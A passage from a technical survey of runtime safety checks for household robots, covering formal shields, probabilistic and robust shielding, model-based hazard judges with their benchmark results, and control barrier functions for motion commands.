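If the robot starts in the winning region, every trace that it produces under the shield obeys the rules, and the shield always leaves at least one action open. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this on the condition that the model includes everything the environment can really do. The model may be coarse, and it may include events that never happen, but it may not leave any out. If something happens that the model excludes, the guarantee lapses. In their construction the game then moves to a state that counts as won for the robot, and from there the shield blocks nothing. Engineers would presumably want an alarm at that point. (A later section covers the ways in which such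 assumptions fail.)

The guarantee also covers only the written rules. In the stove game, no state includes the child's location, so putting the knife on the low table never takes the robot out of the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove a second property, minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if the environment, as modelled, could force a violation afterwards. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action carries some probability of a violation whatever the agent does later. A shield that has only the model and those observations to go on cannot rule out this environment, so it cannot safely allow the action. But the interference is minimal only relative to the model. The stove shield, for example, keeps the robot beside a lit burner even when nobody else is home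 to get in its way.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-million chance of an accident the same as a 50% chance, because it considers only whether an outcome is possible. If any grip can slip, every way of carrying the pan might end in a spill, so the shield forbids them all. Probabilistic shields use a model that also includes how likely each outcome is. This is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$.

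Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventual harm if the robot takes it and then acts as safely as it can:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of harm that any behaviour can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. In their sample program $\delta$ is 0.05, and harm counts if it occurs within 15 steps. When no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky one. The robot is then never stuck, but the threshold no longer holds.

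It is tempting to read $\delta$ as a limit on the total probability of harm, but it isn't one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give a small counterexample. An agent makes two decisions in a row, each between a harmless action and one that causes harm with probability 0.1. A third step then causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. The risky action at the first decision has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, counting the unavoidable last step, so the shield permits it. If nothing goes wrong, the same sum gives 0.19 again at the second decision, and the shield permits the risky action there too. The total probability of harm is

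$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

Each decision passes the test because the calculation leaves out the risk the agent has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield with this limitation and explains that it does so to reduce computation. Small risks add up in the same way over a robot's working life. If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spilling a pan at each meal, the chance of at least one spill in a thousand meals is 63 percent.

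Giving the shield a memory solves only part of the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent. Their proof needs only five states. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss decides between two situations, each offering a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm. An agent that would choose harm only after heads, or only after tails, has a total risk of 0.5, which is allowed. An agent that would choose harm after either has a risk of 1. When the coin lands heads and the agent proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the agent that would choose harm only after heads, which is within the limit. If it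 permits the action after both heads and tails, the agent that would choose harm after either exceeds the limit. At a limit of zero, the ordinary shield has both properties.

A shield that guarantees the limit must therefore block some acceptable agents. Heck and colleagues build a shield from a log of an agent's past decisions. Their method first permits only the safest actions, then goes through the log and permits a further decision whenever the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a simulated corridor with a slippery floor and a pit, a reward-seeking agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125, well within a limit of 0.2. The ordinary shield still blocked 98 percent of its decisions, while the constructed shield blocked about 3 percent. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, a shield with a per-step threshold blocked nothing, and the probability of a bad outcome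 was 0.479. The constructed shield held that probability to 0.01 and allowed 79 percent of decisions. The test environments were small, with 15 to about 87,000 states, and all the probabilities were known exactly.

### Budgets and uncertain probabilities

For a real robot, the probabilities are estimated from data and can be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that very likely contains the true value. The shield assumes the worst values within these intervals. It also tracks a budget, which is the probability of a violation that the robot is still allowed.

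With each action, the agent must also set a budget for each state that might follow. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, so it is 1 where a violation has already occurred. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

In the three-step example, the budget starts at 0.2. If the agent takes the risky action at the first decision, its next budget $b$ must satisfy $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,b \le 0.2$, so $b$ is at most 0.111. The risky action at the second decision needs a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. In the coin example, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5 before the toss, for instance as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This gives the shield the information about the other branch that was missing in Heck and colleagues' setting.

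Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent that complies with the shield stays within the limit if the true probabilities lie in the intervals. They also prove, under further conditions, that for every safe way of behaving, some compliant way earns nearly as much reward.

The tests used three simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. Shields built on single estimates often broke the limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within it, although with very little data the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Each safety test used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the measured rates are rough and the proof is stronger evidence.

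No amount of data shows that an event is impossible. Even if a pan has never slipped in 20,000 trials, the true probability may still be above zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have to assume either that someone knows which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. Collecting the samples is also impractical, because a household robot cannot drop thousands of pans of soup to learn how often they slip, so it would have to rely on a simulator.

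*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier approach that collects the data while the agent trains, uses it to update a model, and rebuilds the shield from that model. The shield allows actions it has no data on, since otherwise the agent could not explore. The shielding reduced the number of accidents considerably but cannot rule them out.

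### A shield for a walking robot

In 2026 Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, applied a shield to a four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode which feet touch the ground, the gait, a speed from 0 to 15, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery and any outside disturbance. The rules include:

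- On slippery ground, the speed is at most 3.
- On a slope steeper than level 8, the robot does not gallop.
- With the battery below level 2, it does not jump.
- After a speed above 10, it slows to 5 or less.

Ordinary LTL formulas use true-or-false predicates, so expressing a speed between 0 and 15 takes four predicates that have no meaning individually. Rodríguez and Sánchez use synthesis modulo theories, which allows arithmetic in formulas, as in $G(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3)$. Their program solves the game in advance and produces a table, together with functions that compute a replacement for an unsafe command. The environment model can also contain rules, for instance that the slope changes by at most two levels per step.

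No physical robot was involved. In simulation, four versions of the robot each went through 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. Without the shield they broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when a language model planned by itself. With the shield they never did. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, and the control loop allows 20. (Rodríguez and Sánchez also report less than 4 milliseconds per step for the language model, which is surprisingly fast for a model of that size, so the timing of the complete system needs confirming on hardware.)

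As with the monitors in the previous section, zero violations mainly confirms that the software enforces its own rules. It doesn't show whether those rules keep the robot upright. In a test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", each unshielded version of the robot had 17 to 36 episodes of instability, but Rodríguez and Sánchez don't give a figure for the shielded ones. The shield changed about 7 percent of commands in that test, and the average speed fell from 11 to 7.

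### Predicting trouble from past runs

A shield's calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible from now on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind AgentSpec, instead predicts what the robot will do if it behaves as it usually does. It records runs of a language-model agent and describes each moment by a few predicates, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. It then counts how often one combination of predicate values follows another. In the paper's stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17 percent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, which is like an MDP but has no choice of action. A standard program uses the chain to compute the probability that the run will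 stay safe, and the monitor intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The monitor either halted the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

| Required probability of staying safe | Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
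| 0.3 | halt | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| 0.5 | halt | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| 0.7 | halt | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| 0.9 | halt | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| 0.9 | warn | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63 to 2.60 percent, but it also prevented about five of every six tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. Without the monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100 percent, which suggests that every run was counted as one or the other. If so, 87 percent of runs at the strictest setting were neither, and the robot was safe largely because it stopped so often. Warning the agent was a better trade-off. It kept four fifths of the completed tasks and removed two thirds of the unsafe outcomes, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

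Some unnecessary stops come from the prediction itself. If an agent often forgets to turn off the stove, its predicted probability of staying safe is low as soon as it lights the burner, even when it would have remembered. A shield would let it continue until the last moment when it could still avoid harm.

The predictions also rest on little data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that a statistical guarantee on household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000. In a separate test on simulated driving, with the threshold set at 0.7, the monitor warned of a violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

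### How quickly the model grows

All these methods need a list of states, or something equivalent, and the list grows exponentially as the description becomes more detailed. Twenty true-or-false predicates have about a million combinations. Ten movable objects that can each be in eight places have more than a billion arrangements. Each rule with a memory multiplies the total by the number of states in its automaton. The walking robot's 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations of command and surroundings. For rules in full LTL, the worst-case time to solve the game is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Most of this work is done before the robot starts. During operation the shield usually only looks up an answer, so it can respond in a fraction of a millisecond.

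The main remedy is to leave irrelevant details out of the model. The stove game needs the robot's location and the burner's timer, but not the contents of the fridge. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the computation needed to build a shield depends on this reduced model and the rules, however complicated the rest of the environment is. But someone has to decide what is irrelevant, and Pranger and Könighofer say that this can take considerable effort and expertise. They automate the step only for a family of simple grid worlds. Könighofer's abstract for a talk at the programming conference ECOOP (2026) describes an accurate model of the world as the central assumption of shielding.

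Another way to reduce the number of states is to compute a separate small shield for each rule. This can fail when the rules interact. A shield for the burner may leave "turn the knob" as the only permitted action when the robot would have to let go of a hot pan's handle to do it, which the shield for the pan forbids. Each shield has kept a safe way open under its own rule, but no action satisfies both. Only a shield computed from a game that includes both rules would steer the robot away from that position in time.

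A list of separate states describes the sliding pan poorly. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that rules for real robots have to cover continuous states and actions. Dividing tilt, speed and grip force into a hundred levels each gives a million cells. Even then, the pan may be secure at one edge of a cell and slipping at the other, so a safe shield has to treat the whole cell as dangerous. Barrier functions, which a later section explains, work with the continuous quantities directly.

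## Hazard judgment by language and vision models

A language or vision-language model might flag the knife on the low table as a hazard even though no written rule forbids it. Its reliability at this is hard to establish, partly because researchers measure three different abilities and often call all of them "safety awareness".

Hazard judgment by language and vision models involves three abilities. The first is avoiding danger while planning. For example, if someone asks the robot to clear the counter without mentioning safety, the plan may or may not put the knife in a drawer. The second is judging a proposed action. A separate model receives "put the knife on the low table", with a picture or description of the room, and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. Only this ability amounts to a runtime check. The third is answering questions about a scene, such as whether anything in a photograph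 of the kitchen looks dangerous. Because no action is proposed, a fork in an idle microwave may count as a hazard even if the robot has only come to wipe the table.

A model's good score on one ability is weak evidence that it has the others. *Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026) placed vision-language agents in 91 dangerous household scenes in a simulator. When asked directly, ten of the twelve agents judged more than 87 percent of the hazardous instructions to be risky. When the agents controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70 percent of episodes. In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

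Earlier tests mostly used obviously dangerous instructions. SafeAgentBench, the benchmark used in AgentSpec's household tests, appeared in December 2024 with 750 tasks. The best of its original baselines rejected only 10 percent of the detailed hazardous tasks, according to Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Its scenes contain fewer than four objects and its tasks take about three steps, according to Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*.

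In newer tests, the danger is in the surroundings. *SAFEMIND* (2025) pairs a harmless instruction with two pictures, one of a safe scene and one of a dangerous scene. For example, "Turn on the microwave" becomes dangerous when the picture shows a cat inside. The fork rule covers only metal, so it would let the robot go ahead.

### From a prompt to a verdict

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. Farag and colleagues give the model the robot's next action and a structured list of the objects in the room, with properties such as material, temperature and whether an appliance is on. The prompt lists four kinds of hazard with an example of each, and includes an instruction to use common sense. The model returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" in one field and its reasoning in another. To turn this into a runtime check, a program reads the verdict and blocks the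 action if it is "unsafe".

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the robot's goal, the actions so far, a camera image and sometimes a written description of the scene. The list of past actions matters for detecting a burner that was left on.

The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the verdict is whatever word it writes in the designated field, which is quite different from evaluating a predicate.

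Designers can guide a model's safety judgments with written principles. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a list of such principles a constitution and introduces a benchmark, ASIMOV, named after the science-fiction writer whose first law forbids robots to harm people. A formal check cannot enforce that law as written, because a program has no definition of "harm" to look up. A model can interpret the word, though another model may interpret it differently. An automatic procedure for amending constitutions raised one constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind report that uses the same benchmark, the score is the share of yes-or-no safety judgments that match people's, so about one in five still differed after the amendment.

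General safety guidelines help some models more than others. When Farag and colleagues added them to a planning prompt, the share of plans that caused no hazard rose from 37 to 70 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 27 to 28 percent for the smaller open model Qwen2.5-72B.

The alternative to prompting is to train a model for the job. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, built a guard that computes

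$$\mathcal{R} : (I, a) \to (r_{\text{bin}},\ r_{\text{type}},\ h),$$

where $I$ is an image of the scene and $a$ is the proposed action in words. The output is a yes-or-no verdict $r_{\text{bin}}$, one of seven types of risk $r_{\text{type}}$ (fire, electricity, falls, cuts, crushing, contamination or chemicals), and a description $h$ of the hazard.

Their standard example is a plant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below it. Watering the plant is risky. AgentSpec's pouring rule, which permits liquid on a list of targets that includes houseplants, would let the robot do it. To teach the guard that the danger comes from the combination of action and scene, Choi and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios and varied each in four ways:

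- The robot waters the plant above the power strip, which is risky.
- The scene contains several hazards, and the guard has to name the one that this action would trigger.
- The power strip is there, but the robot moves it away instead of watering the plant, which is safe.
- The robot waters the plant and there is no power strip, which is also safe.

An image generator then drew the scenes, and a language model checked that each picture showed the intended arrangement. This produced 15,100 image-action pairs, nearly half of them safe. The team used them to fine-tune two small versions of the open model Qwen-3-VL, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. A verdict takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on one graphics card, which is fast enough to check each skill before it runs but far too slow to check each motor command.

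### How accurate the verdicts are

CAPSafe, published in October 2026, includes a direct test of prompted judges. Farag and colleagues asked nine models about 1,000 actions, half safe and half unsafe. They report the share of each kind that the model classified correctly, which converts into misses and false alarms:

| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
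| GPT-5 mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 40.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost never missed a danger, but it would block safe actions often enough to frustrate users. The robot in the first section proposes 1,000 actions, two of which are dangerous. At these rates, Gemini 3 Pro would very probably catch both but also block about 227 safe actions. Qwen3-32B would block about 66 safe actions, with a 16 percent chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous ones.

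All of these judges had perfect information, because they read an accurate description of the room instead of looking at it. Farag and colleagues labeled the hazards using 41 rules, which define causes of hazard by the properties of the objects involved. A formal check with those rules and the same description would therefore score 100 percent. The test measures how well a model reconstructs the rules without being shown them, although the prompt gives a small hint by mentioning "sharp objects placed unsafely" as an example of what to look for.

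The results are much worse with photographs. Choi and colleagues collected 329 real scenes, of which 179 were risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a scene was risky 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for GPT-5.1 and 54.3 percent for the larger trained guard. Answering "risky" every time would have scored 54.4 percent. Four people who judged a sample of 40 scenes averaged 85.6 percent, so the photographs were clear enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro's problem was false alarms, since it called 83.3 percent of the benign scenes risky.

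Choi and colleagues correctly describe their guard as competitive with much larger models, but those models also score poorly on these photographs. Training did help, since the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 47.3 percent before it. On generated images held out from the training set, the guard scored 71.2 percent, while answering "risky" every time would have scored about 64 percent. The guard seems to have learned something about the generated images, but little of it carries over to photographs.

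Judges also assessed simulated household tasks step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88 percent of the risky steps, but only 22 percent of its alarms were correct. The trained guard caught fewer risky steps but raised fewer false alarms, which may be preferable for a robot that has to complete its tasks.

A model can correctly flag a photograph as risky but misidentify the hazard. GPT-5.1 identified the actual hazard in 33.4 percent of the risky photographs it correctly flagged, and the larger trained guard did so in 14.6 percent. This affects what the robot does next. Planners chose the expected remedy 90.4 percent of the time when they received the right type of risk and the right hazard, but only 28.4 percent of the time when both were wrong. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores a decision as fully correct only if the chosen response, the explanation and the next action all fit.

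### Planning ability and danger avoidance

A separate judge would add little if planners reliably applied the same knowledge of danger to their own plans. The largest test of this is DESPITE, a collection of 12,279 planning tasks by Zhang and colleagues. In one example, which closely resembles the kitchen's third hazard, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can put the knife on the table, or open a drawer, put the knife inside and close it.

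Each task is a PDDL problem with a hidden addition. Some actions carry a danger condition $c_a$, and a counter $d$, which starts at zero, goes up when the robot performs such an action in a state where the condition holds:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_a & \text{if } c_a \text{ holds in } s_{i-1},\\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ is the state before action $i$, and $\delta_a$ is the amount that the action adds. Planners call this a conditional effect. For example, putting the knife on the table increases the counter only if `child_near(table)` is true. The input to the model that writes the plan includes the fact that a child is near the table, but not the counter or the condition, so the model has to infer that the child matters. A program then executes the plan symbolically and reads the counter, so the same plan always gets the same verdict, unlike when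 another language model grades it.

The tasks come from three existing sets of household chores, from injury records of US emergency departments, and from a database of social norms. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, turned this material into planning problems. People reviewed the problems that passed automatic checks and threw out about a third.

For each model, Zhang and colleagues report three rates. Feasibility $F$ is the share of tasks for which the plan works, safe or not. Safety $S$ is the share for which the plan works and triggers no danger. Safety intention $SI$ is the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they work. To measure $SI$, the program forces each action's preconditions to be true, runs the plan and checks the counter for triggered dangers.

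They tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. A selection is enough to show the pattern:

| Model | $F$ | $SI$ | $F \times SI$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
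| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2% | 47.2% | 25.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a working plan on only 0.4 percent of tasks, but many of its plans were dangerous. The reported share is 28.3 percent in the paper's abstract and 28.7 percent in its main text. The 0.4-point difference equals the share of plans that did not work, so the larger figure evidently includes those, and 28.3 percent is the rate of plans that work and are dangerous.

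Among the 18 open models, feasibility ran from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while safety intention stayed between 38 and 57 percent. With each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, feasibility rose by 26.8 points on average and safety intention by 4.5. Zhang and colleagues summarize the relation as

$$S \approx F \times SI,$$

which fits the 23 models closely ($R^2 = 0.99$). On this account, a larger model completes more tasks safely mainly because more of its plans work, and hardly because it is more careful.

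The formula is less informative than its fit suggests. When nearly every plan works, $S$ and $SI$ measure almost the same thing, so the formula is almost certain to fit the top rows of the table. In the middle rows it considerably overstates safety, and for Qwen3-Coder it predicts 25 percent when the actual figure is 17. One likely reason is that the safe plan usually needs an extra step, such as opening the drawer, which gives a mediocre planner another chance to fail.

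Safety intention scores may also be too high for weak planners. The program skips any action that the task does not define, so a garbled plan can avoid danger by doing very little. This could explain part of the 41 percent scored by a 3-billion-parameter model that can hardly plan at all. However, Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time.

The conclusion for good planners doesn't depend on the formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found working plans for 93 percent of the tasks, but fewer than half of those plans were safe. Long reasoning before answering didn't reliably fix this either. DeepSeek's thinking mode scored 47.8 points higher than its standard mode in feasibility but only about 10 points higher in safety intention.

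Zhang and colleagues tested the proprietary models in November 2025, a year ago, and stronger models now exist. Three of those they tested (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) scored 71 to 81 percent on safety intention, well above every open model, so something in their training raised it, and later training may have raised it further. The other tests with detailed results in this section also used models from 2025 or earlier. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in 2026, stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. This is encouraging, but detecting a person is a much narrower skill than working out what might injure someone.

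### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

SafetyALFRED tests whether models use what they know. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues planted six kinds of hazard in 30 simulated kitchens and ran each of eleven models twice. In one run the model acted as a judge and said whether the scene contained a hazard. In the other it controlled the robot and had to remove the hazard before continuing its task. Some runs provided only camera images, and others added an accurate written description. For two of the hazards, the results for a strong proprietary and a strong open model were these:

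| Model and hazard | Recognized, image only | Recognized, with description | Removed, image only | Removed, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, metal or flammable object in microwave | 28.6% | 100% | 14.3% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, burner left on | 100% | 100% | 29.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B, metal or flammable object in microwave | 7.1% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B, burner left on | 95.8% | 99.5% | 4.2% | 71.2% |

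With descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized an average of 92.5 percent of hazards and removed 60.1 percent across all six hazard types. Because of the cost, the team ran this model on only 100 examples, so its results for any single hazard type are based on very few cases.

To score on removal, the model has to choose the one correct action and also label its purpose as removing a hazard, whereas a runtime check only has to stop the microwave from starting. Still, this strict scoring can hardly explain a drop from 75.7 to 0.7 percent. When the models went wrong, they mostly continued with the task.

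The recognition scores are limited evidence of good judgment, because a model that reports a hazard in nearly every scene will recognize most of the dangerous ones. In scenes where nobody had planted a hazard, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one 94 percent of the time from images and 87 percent with descriptions, and most of the other models did so more than half the time. A few of these alarms may concern real dangers that happened to be in the simulated kitchen.

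Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then passed the judge's answer to the planner, using two copies of the same model. With this help, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with the microwave hazard in 71.1 percent of cases instead of 0.7. On burners, though, it fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent, and its average over all hazards was still only 32.5. The planner was free to ignore the advice, which it could not do if the judge had the power to block an action. (A later section covers systems that give judges such power.)

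The gap is wider for long plans. The second part of CAPSafe has 243 household tasks averaging about 22 steps, in rooms with 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. Some hazards arise during the work, such as a metal spoon in the microwave or a dirty knife, and others remain afterwards, such as an open fridge or a lit burner. Only 28 percent of plans from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge of single actions, caused no hazard.

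Part of this is arithmetic. A model that handles each hazard correctly 91.8 percent of the time, which is Qwen3-32B's rate for recognizing single unsafe actions, will get through twelve independent hazards with probability

$$0.918^{12} \approx 0.36.$$

Its poor result on whole plans is therefore close to what its good result on single actions predicts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives $0.992^{12} \approx 0.91$, but only 37 percent of its plans were free of hazards. The planner evidently had the relevant knowledge but wasn't using it. Farag and colleagues gave it safety guidelines and examples of careful plans, and asked it to review its plan for hazards before execution. The share of plans without hazards rose to 85 percent, and 78 percent of plans were both safe and successful.

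Asking about danger as a separate question helps a strong model, but it can also make a model too cautious or confused to finish its task. When GPT-5 mini reviewed its plans, the share of completed tasks fell from 80 to 61 percent.

### Where judges go wrong

One cause is the number of irrelevant actions available to the robot. Zhang and colleagues took 50 tasks and added between 2 and 64 actions that had no bearing on the danger to the robot's list of possible actions. Safety intention fell by 10.9 points on average. For GPT-5 mini it fell by 24.4 points, although the model's planning remained almost perfect. Real kitchens allow far more irrelevant actions than a simple test problem, so the published scores are probably too high.

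A model that judges hazards from images must first detect them, and a fork behind a microwave door is harder to see than a lit burner. The second version of ASIMOV was built partly to test such perception. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it covers rare injuries better and adds tasks based on generated video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents the results and lists understanding images and video, and respecting the robot's own physical limits, among the remaining weaknesses. It also notes that smaller models, and models with less computing time for each answer, usually do worse, which is a problem for a check that has to run on a robot and answer quickly.

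Social norms are harder for models than physical dangers. On DESPITE's hard tasks, GPT-5 produced a safe plan for 86.9 percent of tasks with physical dangers and 63.5 percent of tasks involving norms such as privacy. In one example, a delivery robot enters a church during a service instead of waiting for it to end. Zhang and colleagues point out that sensors can detect the effects of a spill or a collision, but not consent or good timing. People also agree less about norms. Human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the tasks derived from the norm database, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

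Models are also biased towards dramatic hazards. When tested on photographs from Choi and colleagues, general-purpose models reported fire, electricity, falls and cuts too often, and missed crushing, contamination and chemicals. Contamination can be hard to see, as on a cutting board that held raw chicken.

Models' verdicts also vary with the prompt and with whether the model is judging or planning. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tried a longer prompt that explained the robot's abilities and included an example. With written scene descriptions, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B's hazard recognition rate fell from 60.8 to 44.4 percent. With images alone, Qwen 3 VL 32B's rate rose from 35.1 to 49.2 percent. Models that reported a nonexistent hazard when judging a scene usually did not act on it when planning for the same scene.

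This inconsistency can also affect research results, because many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. *SAFEMIND*, for instance, uses GPT-4 to judge whether an agent's actions were safe. Choi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with that of three students and found high agreement, but they still advise against relying on model grading where safety is at stake.

### The kitchen again

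A judge adds little to a formal rule for the fork. Qwen 3 VL 32B recognized the hazard in only about three out of four cases, even with an accurate description of the scene. With only a camera image, a judge may overlook the fork just as the rule's detector may. A judge is more useful for microwave hazards that the rule leaves out, such as the cat or a kitchen sponge, which CAPSafe also counts as a hazard.

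Models easily recognize a lit burner, but to notice a forgotten one, a judge needs the history of actions and should run again when the robot declares the task finished. Even then, it may still miss the hazard. After Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its own plans, 62 percent of its unsafe tasks were unsafe because of something left behind at the end, such as a running appliance or an open door. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an image-based guard will miss a stove outside the camera's view.

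The knife hazard justifies using a model judge, but it is uncertain how often a judge would catch it. In CAPSafe's injury category, which includes sharp objects on floors and seats, Gemini 3 Pro caught every unsafe action and Qwen3-32B caught 65 percent, although the category is small and includes no children. The planners in DESPITE faced similar situations, and most chose a dangerous plan about half the time.

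Benchmarks cannot measure how well a judge catches dangers that nobody has thought of, because a person or model must write down each hazard before anyone can score a judge on it. The examples of the knife, the cat and the power strip show only that a judge can catch a hazard missing from one particular list of rules.

A judge could warn that the pan is too full to carry. It cannot help once the pan starts to slide, because the trained guard needs at least half a second to reach a verdict and works on actions described in words. Choi and colleagues say the guard does not extend directly to vision-language-action models, which output movement instead. In *Look Before You Jump In*, vision-language-action models almost never refused a dangerous instruction. They caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks, and further training on the tasks made them more harmful. The next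 section covers frontier models that judge motion commands.

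## Checking motion for collisions, drops and spills

Once the robot has lifted the pan of soup, a check has to work on the motion commands. Engineers can limit each command with a barrier function, or they can train a model to predict the result of the next second of movement and block the movement if the model predicts a collision, drop or spill.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h(x)$ assigns a number to each continuous state $x$ of the robot, positive where the state is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For a gripper near an obstacle, $h$ could be the remaining clearance. For the pan, it could be the largest acceptable tilt minus the actual tilt. The safe set is

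$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\},$$

and the aim is that a robot that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ never leaves it. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that this holds exactly when $h$ never decreases at the boundary. A filter built on that condition alone would do nothing until the last instant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present the modern version, which applies throughout the safe set:

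$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $u$ is the command, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under it, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Often $\alpha(h)$ is a constant times $h$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available command that meets the condition.

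Ames and colleagues' main theorem is that a controller that always meets the condition keeps the robot in the safe set, provided $h$ qualifies and the controller is smooth enough. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out, the same condition makes $h$ rise again, which brings the robot back.

To apply this to a learned model, a filter takes the model's command $u_{\text{model}}$ and looks for the nearest command that meets the condition:

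$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{model}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

For the robots this theory covers, $\dot h$ is a linear function of $u$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $u$, so finding the nearest safe command is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. The filter doesn't change a command that already meets the condition.

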